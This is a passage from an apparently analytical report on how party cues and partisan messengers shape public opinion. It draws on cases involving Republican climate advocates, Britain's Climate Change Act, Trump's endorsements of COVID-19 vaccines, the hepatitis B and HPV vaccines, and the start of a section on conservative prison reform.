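The sponsor also affected whether people were willing to act. Among Republicans, 30% offered to email their representative in support of a Republican proposal, compared with 22% for a Democratic one. Among Democrats, 30% offered to do so for a Republican proposal and 43% for a Democratic one. A Republican in Congress whose party had just rejected a Democratic bill would hear from relatively few Republican constituents who liked it.

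Participants also guessed how ordinary supporters of each party would react. They expected Republicans to rate a Democratic policy at −0.82, but the actual average was close to zero. Democrats were also much more open to Republican policies than participants expected. Such mistakes may discourage Republicans from speaking up by making them feel more isolated than they are.

Van Boven and Sherman describe an experiment on a real policy, a carbon tax that Washington state put to voters in 2016. The tax had supporters and opponents among politicians and activists on both the left and the right, so the researchers could truthfully present either side's endorsements. Democrats and Republicans were further apart when they read about Democratic support and Republican opposition than when they read the reverse. In Australia, Green and conservative voters moved closer together on emissions trading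 when they learned that leaders of both main parties supported it. That result is more encouraging than the one from Merkley and Stecula's 2019 experiment, in which strong Republicans who saw a consensus cue were no less sceptical than those who saw no cue.

However, participants in Van Boven and colleagues' experiment, like those in Cohen's, always received both parties' cues together, so the results cannot show which cue raised Republican support. The in-party cue also described a party acting together, which is a much stronger cue than a single dissenter can give. A voter who heard Inglis propose a carbon tax in 2009 could easily find out that most other Republicans disagreed with him.

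### When the Republican label fails

Menglin Zhou's experiment in *Full of Hot Air* (2016) came closer to Inglis's situation, with a lone former congressman calling for government action. Zhou recruited 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents in 2014 and randomly divided them into nine groups. Eight groups read an argument from a fictional former congressman. He was described as a Republican to some and a Democrat to others, and he appealed to the economy, national security, moral duty or natural disasters. The economic argument included a real quotation from Inglis. The ninth group read only a neutral sentence about climate change.

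None of the arguments raised support for government action. On a scale from 0 to 18, the neutral group averaged 8.6, and all eight other groups scored lower. The four groups that heard from a Republican averaged about 1.2 points below the neutral group, and those that heard from a Democrat averaged about 1.5 points below. The Republican's argument about national security lowered support the most, by 2.5 points.

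With about 53 people in each group, these estimates are rough, and five of the eight falls could easily be due to chance. But if a Republican speaker had a strong advantage, the four Republican groups should have looked clearly different from the Democratic ones. Zhou asked people whether they wanted more regulation, higher taxes on polluters and action through government, all of which many Republicans oppose for other reasons. Benegal and Scruggs corrected a fact, which is easier for a Republican listener to accept.

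The newest study also found little benefit from a conservative speaker. Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people respond better to someone who shares their politics. They chose a 10% federal tax on meat, which they expected conservatives to dislike. In their first study, 651 people read the same argument for the tax from an organization with conservative, liberal or bipartisan values. Two weeks before reading it and again afterwards, participants said how likely they were to promote the tax to friends and family. Matching the organization to the reader's party made no overall difference. A conservative source did somewhat better than the others with Republicans for whom politics was not an important part of their identity, but strongly committed Republicans hardly changed their answers, whatever the source.

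The second study measured attitudes instead of plans to persuade other people, and made the speakers more vivid. Its 417 Democrats and 438 Republicans heard from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company. The professor did better with Democrats than with Republicans, though the effect was small. The radio host had no such advantage with Republicans, who felt they had little in common with him. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that a conservative audience may find it hard to identify with anyone who wants to tax meat. People seem to judge whether a speaker is on their side partly by what the speaker asks for.

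A meat tax is an extreme case, and both studies could have missed small effects. But joint messengers did not look especially powerful in a much larger experiment, either. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The one that described Joe Biden and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell celebrating a bipartisan law at the White House was not among the most effective. Most of the approaches did little to make Republicans more active on climate change. The main exception, which did not depend on a Republican politician, was an appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred. It raised Republicans' willingness to give money or move their savings by 7 points on a 100-point scale.

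### How long the effects last

Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how long their videos' effects lasted. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether anything had changed.

The best available evidence comes from *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, an experiment in which 2,588 people read either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages persuaded no more people than one at first, but after a week 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message. By eight weeks the advantage was gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. The results were similar across the parties, and nobody seemed to move in the opposite direction.

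The researchers varied the number of messages but not the speaker, so it is possible that the effect of an endorsement from a trusted Republican would last longer. But a single advertisement probably cannot change a party's opinion for more than a few weeks, particularly if the party's supporters keep hearing the opposite from their own leaders. Gingrich qualified his message within weeks, and a campaign would need Republicans willing to repeat theirs for years.

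### Why few Republicans took the role

The experiments involve no risk for the speaker. Researchers can attribute a statement to a Republican without asking whether any Republican would make it, but a member of Congress has to consider the next primary. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do tend to be more interested in politics than the rest of their party. In Zhou's experiment, Republicans with a strong interest in politics reacted worst, and the Republican congressman's economic and security arguments each lowered their support for government action by about 4 points out of 18.

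A candidate can lose a Republican primary by supporting a policy that most of the district's Republicans would accept. Suppose that 60 of every 100 Republicans in a district would accept a carbon tax and 40 would not. If 10 of the 60 vote in the primary and 20 of the 40 do, a candidate who supports the tax faces primary voters who oppose it two to one. Persuading another 7 of every 100 Republicans would help the candidate very little unless those people also voted in the primary.

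David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, told Van Boven and colleagues that the effect continues inside Congress. Voters in safe Republican districts choose very conservative nominees, who then elect the party's leaders, and the leaders influence committee assignments and which bills move forward. A Republican who supports climate action may therefore lose influence even if their voters forgive them. Skaggs thought the same process works among Democrats.

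Social pressure keeps others quiet. Inglis described speaking to Republicans in Utah, where polluted air gets trapped over Salt Lake City. Nobody asked a question, because anyone who did risked an attack from the loudest person in the room, but people told him privately that something had to be done. In the 2016 survey by Van Boven and colleagues, Republicans underestimated other Republicans' acceptance of climate change, estimating an average of 0.41 on a scale from −3 to +3 when the true average was 0.67. Correcting that mistake might encourage more of them to speak, but it would not remove the danger from a well-organized minority that votes in every primary.

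The risk may also be smaller than politicians believe. McCain won a presidential nomination while supporting cap-and-trade. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, negotiated with Democrats over a climate bill in 2009 and 2010, drew a formal rebuke from a local branch of his party, and won his next primary. But he had withdrawn before the Senate could vote on a bill. Inglis's defeat stands out partly because so few Republicans have tested how much support for climate action their voters would tolerate.

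### Who pays for the message

Some donors punish Republicans who support climate action, and others pay to spread those Republicans' message. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group backed by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, asked candidates to sign a pledge to oppose any climate law that increased government revenue, and hundreds did. Inglis's carbon tax would have complied with the pledge, since he wanted to cut other taxes by the same amount, but he still faced a challenge from the right.

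A Republican who loses conservative donors may be tempted to accept help from Democrats, as Gingrich did when he appeared in an advertisement from Gore's organization, the Alliance for Climate Protection. In 2011, Romney's campaign attacked the advertisement in a document preserved by The American Presidency Project, pointing out that George Soros's foundation had given the Alliance $5 million in 2008. Soros is a major donor to liberal causes and a frequent target of Republican criticism. Because Gore and Soros had backed the advertisement, Gingrich's endorsement looked to many Republicans like a Democratic cue.

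A Republican speaker is persuasive because listeners believe the speaker has nothing to gain from the other party. Democratic money weakens that belief once an opponent publicizes the funding, as one probably will in a contested primary. Conservative money would avoid the problem, but few conservative donors have wanted climate action. An organization with mostly Democratic donors could still support research or talk privately to Republican staff, but putting its name on a Republican's advertisement would be riskier.

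## Britain's cross-party climate policy

Conservative leaders in Britain spoke for climate action early, and their party later competed with Labour to look greener. Margaret Thatcher, prime minister from 1979 to 1990, raised the subject on 27 September 1988 in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. She said people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself" (quoted by All Our Yesterdays, a climate history website). Television companies did not bother to film the speech. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* suggests that she was looking for issues that would matter to voters once economic problems no longer dominated politics.

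Thatcher took the same message to the United Nations in November 1989. In May 1990 she opened a climate research centre in Berkshire and said that ignoring scientists' early warning would be "a great risk with future generations". She later changed her mind. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, dates her early concern from 1988 to 1993 and describes her later scepticism as complete. The blog opposes climate policy and has an interest in claiming a famous convert, but even by its account her views changed only after she left office.

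Her speeches alone cannot explain Britain's later consensus. George H. W. Bush also promised to act on the greenhouse effect in 1988, and the Republicans turned against climate policy anyway. For a time the Conservatives seemed to be turning against it too. Under William Hague, who led them from 1997 to 2001, they promised to abolish a new levy on business energy use and supported hauliers and farmers whose protests over fuel prices emptied the country's petrol pumps.

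### How the parties came to compete

Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, came up with the idea for a climate law in late 2004 while discussing the government's failure to cut emissions. Their draft bill required emissions to fall by 3% every year. Carter and Childs write in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* that the group deliberately left open how the government should meet the targets, and did not rule out nuclear power. Clinton's energy tax, by contrast, had favoured solar and wind power over nuclear. One MP from each of the three main parties introduced the British bill in Parliament in 2005, and 412 MPs eventually backed the campaign.

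Tony Blair's Labour government still saw no need for a law. It had fought hard with business over the levy, and the fuel protests had frightened it. In December 2005, after losing three general elections in a row, the Conservatives chose David Cameron as leader. He used the environment to soften the party's image, and posed with a husky on a trip to the Arctic. On 1 September 2006, a few months after Gore's film opened in the United States, he endorsed the Friends of the Earth campaign and published his own climate bill.

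Labour now risked looking less green than its main rival. A former aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembered him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against a bill. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) also quotes Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, who believes Cameron's enthusiasm allowed Miliband to win over a sceptical Treasury. The government announced a bill in November 2006.

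Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, call the parties' competition to propose stronger climate policy a "competitive consensus". Once Labour had agreed in principle to a climate law, its opponents could stand out only by asking for a stronger one. Cameron wanted an independent body with the power to adjust the targets, which Labour refused. In the bill's final stages in the House of Commons, the Conservative Gregory Barker proposed an emissions standard for power stations, and the government defeated it by 280 votes to 202.

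Cameron had demanded the bill while the prime minister was resisting it, so he could claim its passage as his own achievement. He therefore had little to lose from the government's success, unlike the American senators Frances Lee studied.

Labour's plans became much more ambitious. Carter and Jacobs report that Labour expected the new measures in its climate programme of March 2006 to save 2 to 3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and those in its plan of July 2009 to save more than 9 million. These figures do not show how much the measures actually saved. The history also relies heavily on interviews with participants, and Mike Childs, who cowrote the account of the campaign, had helped to run it. But the evidence for Cameron's public demands and Labour's change of policy does not depend on anyone's memory.

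### The Climate Change Act 2008

The Commons passed the bill on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, according to *Commons Journal 264* (House of Commons, 2008). Other accounts give 465 to 5 because they include the tellers, the MPs who count the votes on each side. That count includes 131 Conservatives for the bill and five against.

The Conservatives were less united than the result suggests. Roughly 60 of the party's nearly 200 MPs did not vote. The bill had passed an earlier stage in June by 344 votes to 3, but a Labour MP complained in a motion that far fewer than a third of opposition MPs had supported it (UK Parliament, 2008). Some absentees no doubt stayed away because the result was certain, while others may have disliked the bill but preferred not to defy their leader.

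The Act committed Britain to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. Until then, the government must set a legal limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period, and must set it 12 years in advance. Worthington had wanted budgets because a target for a single year does not limit emissions in the years before it.

Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach 80 in ten years. If it cuts 2 units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If it does nothing for nine years and then cuts 20 units at once, it emits 980. Both paths meet the target, but the second emits about 10% more. A carbon budget limits total emissions over a period, so a government that delays has to make deeper cuts later in the same period.

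The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts. It recommends the size of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers have to reply to the committee but can reject its advice, and often do. They can also choose their own policies, as long as those policies can meet the budgets.

This arrangement survived several changes of government. A new prime minister inherited budgets that already covered the next decade and had to ask Parliament to change the law to abandon them. If ministers fell behind, the opposition could use the annual reports to criticise them. Campaigners could also go to court, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that Conservative governments' plans for meeting a carbon budget were unlawful.

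For years Conservative leaders added to the law. Cameron's coalition with the Liberal Democrats adopted a fourth carbon budget. The Grantham Research Institute's *The Climate Change Act* notes that the first four budgets all passed almost unanimously. In 2019 Theresa May's government raised the 2050 target to net zero, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. In 2021, under Boris Johnson, Parliament approved a sixth budget that required a 78% cut in emissions by about 2035.

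Parliament passed some of these commitments with little argument. Smeeton, in *Analysis*, notes that the sixth budget went through a committee without a full Commons debate. In Zaller's terms, voters heard few opposing cues about the targets, so those who followed politics closely had little reason to divide by party. But voters also heard little about the costs, so a party could threaten the consensus by campaigning on them.

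### The gap between voters

The best direct comparison of British and American voters is a 2021 Pew Research Center survey that asked people how much they would change the way they live and work because of climate change. AI Impacts lists Britain among the countries where left and right did not differ significantly in the share willing to make "a lot of" or "some" changes, whereas the American gap was the widest of all.

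Pew's result is an imperfect measure of party opinion because it compares left with right, and some people on each side would have voted for neither Labour nor the Conservatives. A single survey also cannot show whether the British gap had been growing or shrinking. Labour and Conservative voters may have moved apart since 2021, when the leaders of both parties still supported net zero.

### The end of the consensus

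Some Conservatives had regretted the Act long before their leaders did. The Adam Smith Institute's *Parliament goes hostile on climate change* describes a debate in which the Conservative MP David Davies apologized for voting for the Act. The leadership began to shift in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak weakened several net zero policies and argued that Britain had already gone further than other countries. His party lost the 2024 election to Labour. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party to the right of the Conservatives, promised to "ditch net-zero" and was leading the polls by October 2025.

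On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. She said that climate change was real but that the Act's targets were making Britain poorer. In *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the party promised to replace the Act with a strategy that put cheap energy first. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" that upended 17 years of agreement between the main parties.

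The change was plain in June 2026, when no Conservative supported the seventh carbon budget in the Commons vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

| Commons vote | For | Against | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Bill, October 2008 | 463 | 3 | 131 for, 5 against (including tellers) |
| Seventh carbon budget, June 2026 | 329 | 93 | 0 for, 87 against (including tellers) |

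All six Reform MPs who voted also opposed the budget, including the former Conservative ministers Robert Jenrick and Suella Braverman. The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret that the budget would raise energy prices and harm industry, but the budget still became law.

In late 2026 the Act is still in force, and Labour has a large majority in the Commons. But *Will Labour's Climate Policies Stick?* (2026), from CAST, a British research centre on climate and society, concludes that the cross-party consensus has "evaporated". It adds that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, seems to emphasise climate change less. Mortimer's *Conservative Plan to Scrap Solar Rules for New Homes* (2026) reports that in October the Conservatives promised to abolish planned green standards for new homes. The Act's future depends on the next general election, which is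 due by August 2029.

So far, British Conservatives have mostly attacked the cost of cutting emissions, whereas many Republicans also deny that people are causing global warming. Reform goes further than the Conservatives, and Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) counts 45 false or misleading claims by the party about climate and energy.

### Did voters or leaders move first?

Badenoch announced her pledge when Reform was already ahead in the polls, so she may have been following voters her party had lost. But they may not have left over climate policy. University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns* reports that most Reform voters do not necessarily oppose climate action. If so, Badenoch copied a Reform policy without much evidence that it had attracted those voters.

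Conservative politicians also changed position faster than public opinion usually does. As a minister in 2021, Badenoch had promised to put affordability and fairness at the heart of "our reforms to reach net-zero". Claire Coutinho, the Conservative energy spokeswoman, attacked the Act at the party's 2025 conference. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets.

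This suggests that the leaders moved before most of their voters, as we would expect from Lenz's research. A firm answer would require surveys that asked Conservative voters, preferably the same people, the same questions before and after 2023. Voters and politicians may also both have started to worry about the cost of net zero when energy bills rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, mainly because gas became more expensive.

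Competition for votes helped produce the Act and later helped undo the consensus behind it. In 2006 a green policy helped Cameron appeal to moderate Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, but by 2025 Badenoch was losing voters to a party on her right. The Act made it harder for a government to drop its targets quietly, but it could not stop an opposition leader from campaigning to repeal it.

### How far the comparison holds

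The British case lends some support to Heninger's view that the American division was avoidable, and it fits Tesler's comparison of conservatives across countries. But Britain and the United States differ in other ways that could explain much of the contrast.

A British party leader has far more control over policy than an American one. Cameron could commit his party to a climate law, and most of his MPs either voted for it or stayed away. None of them faced a primary like the one that ended Bob Inglis's career in Congress. A British government with a majority can also pass a law without opposition votes, so Labour needed the Conservatives only to keep the Act once they returned to power.

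British broadcasters, unlike American ones, must cover politics with due impartiality, so no British news channel could have treated Cameron in 2006 the way Fox News treated Gore. British newspapers have no such duty, and several campaign against net zero.

Fossil fuels divided British politics differently from American politics. Britain had large oil companies, but its coal miners' union was allied with Labour and had fought Thatcher's Conservative government in a strike in 1984 and 1985. When the Conservatives opened the electricity industry to competition, power companies replaced coal with gas, and emissions fell during the 1990s with almost no climate policy. British Conservatives could therefore support emissions targets without threatening many of their own voters' jobs, which was much harder for a Republican from a coal or oil state.

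Religion is probably a less important reason for the difference between Britain and America. White evangelical Protestants, who are more sceptical about climate change than most Americans, make up a large part of the Republican electorate. The Conservatives do not depend on any religious group of that size.

These differences make it risky to credit Thatcher and Cameron with the whole contrast between the two countries. The same differences do less to explain why Britain's consensus broke down after 2023, since its electoral system, religious make-up and fossil fuel industry changed little in those years. Reform's rise and higher energy bills are more likely causes.

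## Republican endorsements of COVID-19 vaccination

Donald Trump advocated COVID-19 vaccination at least some of the time, and no campaign for climate action has had a Republican advocate as popular with the party's voters. In 2020 his administration paid drug companies to develop and manufacture the vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, and the first Americans outside clinical trials received them that December. Republicans could have treated the vaccines as their president's achievement, yet within a year they were much less likely than Democrats to have been vaccinated.

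The parties had similar views at the start of the pandemic. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, according to *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They soon divided over masks and distancing, while Trump played down the danger. By September 2020 most Republicans said they would not get a vaccine, and Democrats were more evenly split, according to KFF's *COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (2021). Some Democrats distrusted a vaccine that Trump was promising before an election. Kamala Harris, then running for vice president, said in October that she would take it if doctors recommended it, but not if only Trump did. YouGov found that the partisan gap narrowed that autumn, then widened again.

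In January 2021 Joe Biden became president and took over vaccine distribution. Trump was vaccinated privately that month, while Mike Pence, Biden and Harris were vaccinated in public. Republican politicians often played down the disease and repeated false claims about the vaccines.

| Date and measure | Democrats, or counties Biden won | Republicans, or counties Trump won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
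| February 2021, vaccinated or planning to be | 83% | 56% | 27 points |
| October 2021, vaccinated | 91% | 62% | 29 points |
| January 2022, fully vaccinated, by county | 65% | 52% | 13 points |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *77% think vaccinations will benefit U.S. economy* (2021), the second from Larsen, Ryan and colleagues' *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), and the third from KFF's *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates Continues* (2022). The county gap is smaller because every county contains supporters of both parties. According to Brookings' *For COVID-19 vaccinations, party affiliation matters more than race and ethnicity*, the county gap grew from 2.2 points in April 2021, when many people were still waiting for a dose, to 12.9 points by mid-September.

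Most Republicans were already reluctant to be vaccinated while Trump was president, so hostility to Biden cannot have started the division. KFF found that 73% of vaccinated Republicans considered vaccination a personal choice, while 81% of vaccinated Democrats considered it everyone's responsibility. Many vaccinated Republicans would therefore have objected to a rule requiring vaccination, so not all the resistance concerned the vaccines themselves.

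### Endorsements from Trump and Biden

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink, James Chu and colleagues randomly assigned Republicans to see Trump endorsing the vaccines, Biden endorsing them, or neutral material. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw Trump's endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than the Biden group's and 5.7% higher than the neutral group's.

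Biden's endorsement therefore had little effect on Republicans' own vaccination plans, which were only slightly weaker than in the neutral group. However, Republicans who saw it were less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated, and had more negative attitudes toward the vaccine. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed the Republican cue because they would do what they were told. On that account, Trump's endorsement worked mainly by showing Republicans what their leaders wanted, not by giving them new reasons to trust the vaccine.

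In a smaller experiment that March, *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared messages from Trump and a doctor among 387 Trump voters who were not fully vaccinated. Some heard Trump praise the vaccine on Fox News. Others heard five facts from the doctor, Tom Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the group that saw no video, 35% said they would not get fully vaccinated, compared with 34% of those who heard Frieden and 24% of those who heard Trump.

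The facts had come from a widely reported focus group, whose Republican members found them persuasive and said that Trump would not change their minds. Like Cohen's students, they may have underestimated how much they followed their party. But the experiment's result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Robertson and colleagues excluded the 50 people who had already had a first dose. Trump also made his own arguments in the interview, so the effect may not have come entirely from his name.

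The largest set of experiments gives less reason to rely on politicians. Baxter-King and colleagues asked people how likely they were to get a vaccine, and told some of them that a particular person had endorsed it. In other experiments they gave people facts about the virus and the vaccines.

| Message | Who answered | Average change in intention | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
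| Trump's endorsement, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 points | Fell among Democrats, rose among strong Republicans |
| Endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 points | No clear difference |
| Biden's endorsement, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 points | No clear difference |
| Barack Obama's endorsement, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 points | No clear difference |
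| Facts about the winter surge and boosters, autumn 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | More than +8 points | No clear difference |

In October 2020, Trump's endorsement divided Republicans and Democrats in their intentions to get vaccinated, as cue theory predicts, and lowered intentions on average. Neither effect appeared when the question named Fauci alongside Trump. By the following spring, none of the eight endorsements tested, including Trump's, raised intentions on average.

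Endorsements from Biden and Obama lowered vaccination intentions even among unvaccinated Democrats. This surprised the researchers, and ordinary partisan backlash cannot explain it. Many willing Democrats had already been vaccinated by then, so those who remained may have felt little loyalty to the party. An endorsement from any famous person may also have made them wonder why the vaccine needed one.

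The success of the booster facts also calls for caution, because the people who read them were already fully vaccinated and were probably easier to persuade than people who had turned down every dose. Some of the other factual messages had almost no effect on anyone.

### Trump's YouTube advertisement

Larsen and colleagues counted vaccine doses, because people who tell a researcher they will get vaccinated may never do so. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 showing a 27-second YouTube advertisement made mostly from news clips. It opened with a newsreader saying that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine, then played part of his Fox News interview.

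The researchers had reason to choose Trump. When they surveyed unvaccinated Republicans in August and September, 40% had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% in their own doctor's, 11% in Fauci's and 8% in Biden's.

They selected 2,168 counties where no more than half of the residents were fully vaccinated and randomly chose about half of these counties to receive the advertisement. It appeared 11.6 million times, to about 6 million people. The researchers then compared the rise in first doses in the two groups of counties, allowing for population. The calculation for the 1,014 advertised counties with usable records was:

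- Extra first doses in the average county: about 103
- Extra doses in total: 1,014 × 102.6 = about 104,000
- Cost per extra dose: $96,409 ÷ 104,036 = about 93 cents

At that price the campaign would be much cheaper than cash payments, which cost $24 for each extra vaccination in a Swedish experiment. But the estimate of 103 extra doses per county has a standard error of 79, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer doses to 257 more. The researchers reported a one-tailed p-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05. At the pessimistic end of their 90% interval, each extra dose would have cost about $59.

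They used a one-tailed test, which does not test for harm, because they thought the advertisement was unlikely to put anyone off vaccination. Research on backlash makes that assumption less plausible, since Trump's endorsement had put Democrats off a year earlier. But few Democrats were still unvaccinated by October 2021, so any such harm was probably small.

The result also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. They decided only after the campaign had ended to allow for different growth in large and small counties. When they measured the percentage of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even by their looser standard. The central estimate implies that about one in 58 viewers got vaccinated because of the advertisement. That seems high for something viewers could skip after five seconds, especially as a review of 40 field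 experiments on political campaigning found an average effect of zero.

The experiment did not test an advertisement with a different speaker, a weakness it shares with the test of conservative climate advertisements, so a good advertisement featuring a nurse might have worked as well. The researchers later talked to social media and pharmaceutical companies about a larger campaign, but the companies were very hesitant to use Trump. An advocate whom one party trusts can be unacceptable to the organizations that would have to pay for or carry the message.

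### Trump's supporters boo

The advertisement seemed to work better in counties where Trump had less support. The estimated effect was 259 doses higher in counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016 than in the others. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced more social pressure against vaccination, some of which Trump had already faced himself.

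At a rally in Cullman, Alabama, on 21 August 2021, Donald Trump told the crowd, "I recommend, take the vaccines." Some people booed and others cheered, according to Mediaite's *Trump Tells Alabama Rally Crowd He Recommends the Covid Vaccine*. He replied, "That's okay, that's alright. You got your freedoms," and added that he had taken the vaccine himself. The following month he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he probably wouldn't get a booster.

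Trump got a booster anyway. When he told an audience in Dallas on 19 December, some of them booed again. Associated Press' *Trump reveals he got COVID-19 booster shot to a booing crowd* reports that he waved the boos away and told people to "take credit" for vaccines that had saved tens of millions of lives. He said that his supporters were "playing right into their hands" by rejecting them. The crowd cheered when he said, "No mandates." He presented vaccination as a Republican achievement that Democrats wanted to steal, which is about as strong an in-party cue as a politician can give.

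For a few days, Trump defended the vaccines more strongly. When the conservative commentator Candace Owens questioned them in an interview, he answered that the people who became very ill were those who hadn't taken them. Biden said it might be one of the few things they agreed on. *Ex-President Trump pushes back on anti-vaccine talking points* (Keith, 2021) reports that Trump appreciated the praise, but that the White House had not asked him to work with it.

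Trump later stopped endorsing the vaccines. In June 2023, while running for president again, he declined to say whether they worked. The Hill's *Trump won’t say if COVID vaccines work* (2023) reports that he told Fox News, "as a Republican, it's not a great thing to talk about". His main rival, Florida governor Ron DeSantis, had already asked for a grand jury investigation into the vaccines. That October, Trump reposted claims that DeSantis had been too active in promoting the vaccines, according to KFF Health News' *GOP Presidential Hopefuls Use Trump’s Covid Record to Court Vaccine Skeptics*.

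Followers evidently constrain their leaders, as Zaller came to believe, and this applies even to a leader with an unusual hold over his party. But Trump was partly facing an attitude he had encouraged by repeatedly undermining public health advice as president.

The people who booed Trump were probably a minority of his supporters. By October 2021, 59% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had received at least one dose. KFF also found that by January 2022, the booster rate among fully vaccinated people was 37% both in counties Trump had won and in counties Biden had won. Trump could therefore have persuaded some Republicans and still been hurt politically for doing so, since people who quietly get vaccinated don't make themselves heard at a rally. Republicans who favoured climate action had the same problem with primary voters.

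### The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies how people judge risks, thinks some vaccines avoid party conflict because politicians never become their messengers. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), he compares the vaccines for two sexually transmitted viruses: hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer, and human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer.

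The CDC recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children in the 1990s. State health boards already had the power to set school vaccine requirements, and they added this vaccine with little public argument. Most parents heard about it from their children's doctor.

The HPV vaccine reached the public differently. Merck obtained fast-track approval for the first one, Gardasil, in 2006. The approval covered only girls and women at first, because only they faced a risk serious enough to justify the faster review. Merck then paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Kahan believes the company wanted to dominate the market before a rival vaccine arrived. As a result, parents first heard about the vaccine through a political dispute over whether the state should require 11- and 12-year-old girls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted infection.

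Merck also chose its allies badly. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights. It also made large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives and ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, suggest that Merck may have hoped Perry would balance Women in Government. But journalists discovered the contributions, the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign. Perry's support did little to help once people knew about the money, much as Gingrich's climate advertisement suffered from its connection with Gore and Soros.

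Dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine, but only Virginia's legislature did so, after Merck agreed to open a factory there. Rhode Island required it in 2015 through the usual administrative process. By 2013, 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course, while hepatitis B vaccination coverage stayed at about 90% during the dispute.

Kahan's explanation draws on an earlier experiment with Braman and colleagues. *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?* found that people with opposed cultural values disagreed about the HPV vaccine, and disagreed more after reading balanced information about it, but also gave great weight to the views of public health experts. Kahan concludes that most parents would have trusted their doctor if nobody had made the vaccine a sign of which side they were on. Unvaccinated Republicans' confidence in their own doctor's advice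 on COVID-19 vaccines fell from 35% in spring 2021 to 23% by late summer, which is consistent with this idea.

This account is an interpretation of two cases, and Kahan and Landrum describe it as an inference. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents had less reason to associate its vaccine with sex. School requirements explain part of the difference in uptake, since parents are more likely to choose a vaccine their child needs to enrol. Nobody can tell whether religious conservatives would have accepted the HPV vaccine if health boards had introduced it, although some of their organizations had promised not to oppose its approval as long as it was voluntary.

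The quiet route also depends on an agency that already has authority to act. State health boards had that authority for childhood vaccines, but Congress has not given any agency similar authority to require safety measures for advanced AI. Supporters of such requirements have to persuade legislators first, which makes a public political campaign much harder to avoid.

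## Conservative advocates of prison reform and the First Step Act

In most states, supporters of shorter prison sentences also need the votes of Republican legislators. Reducing imprisonment was long a liberal cause, while Republicans won elections from the 1960s onward by promising to be tough on crime. In Cato Unbound's *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (2016), the political scientist Steven Teles counted eight states under full Democratic control, with 343,722 people in prison or jail. The other states held 1.71 million, so freeing everyone in the Democratic states would have cut the total by only about a sixth.

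By then, conservatives had begun to sponsor reforms. Texas adopted reforms in 2007, and five other Southern states followed between 2010 and 2014. Republicans controlled both legislative houses in all six states, as Teles and David Dagan note in *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015). Their book *Prison Break* (2016) argues that conservatives took up reform because people with unquestioned standing in the movement told them it was consistent with their beliefs.

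### From prison ministry to Right on Crime

Chuck Colson, an aide to President Nixon, went to prison for crimes connected with the Watergate scandal. After his release in 1975, he founded Prison Fellowship, a Christian ministry to prisoners and their families. He persuaded many evangelicals that prisoners deserved compassion, but not that the justice system was at fault.

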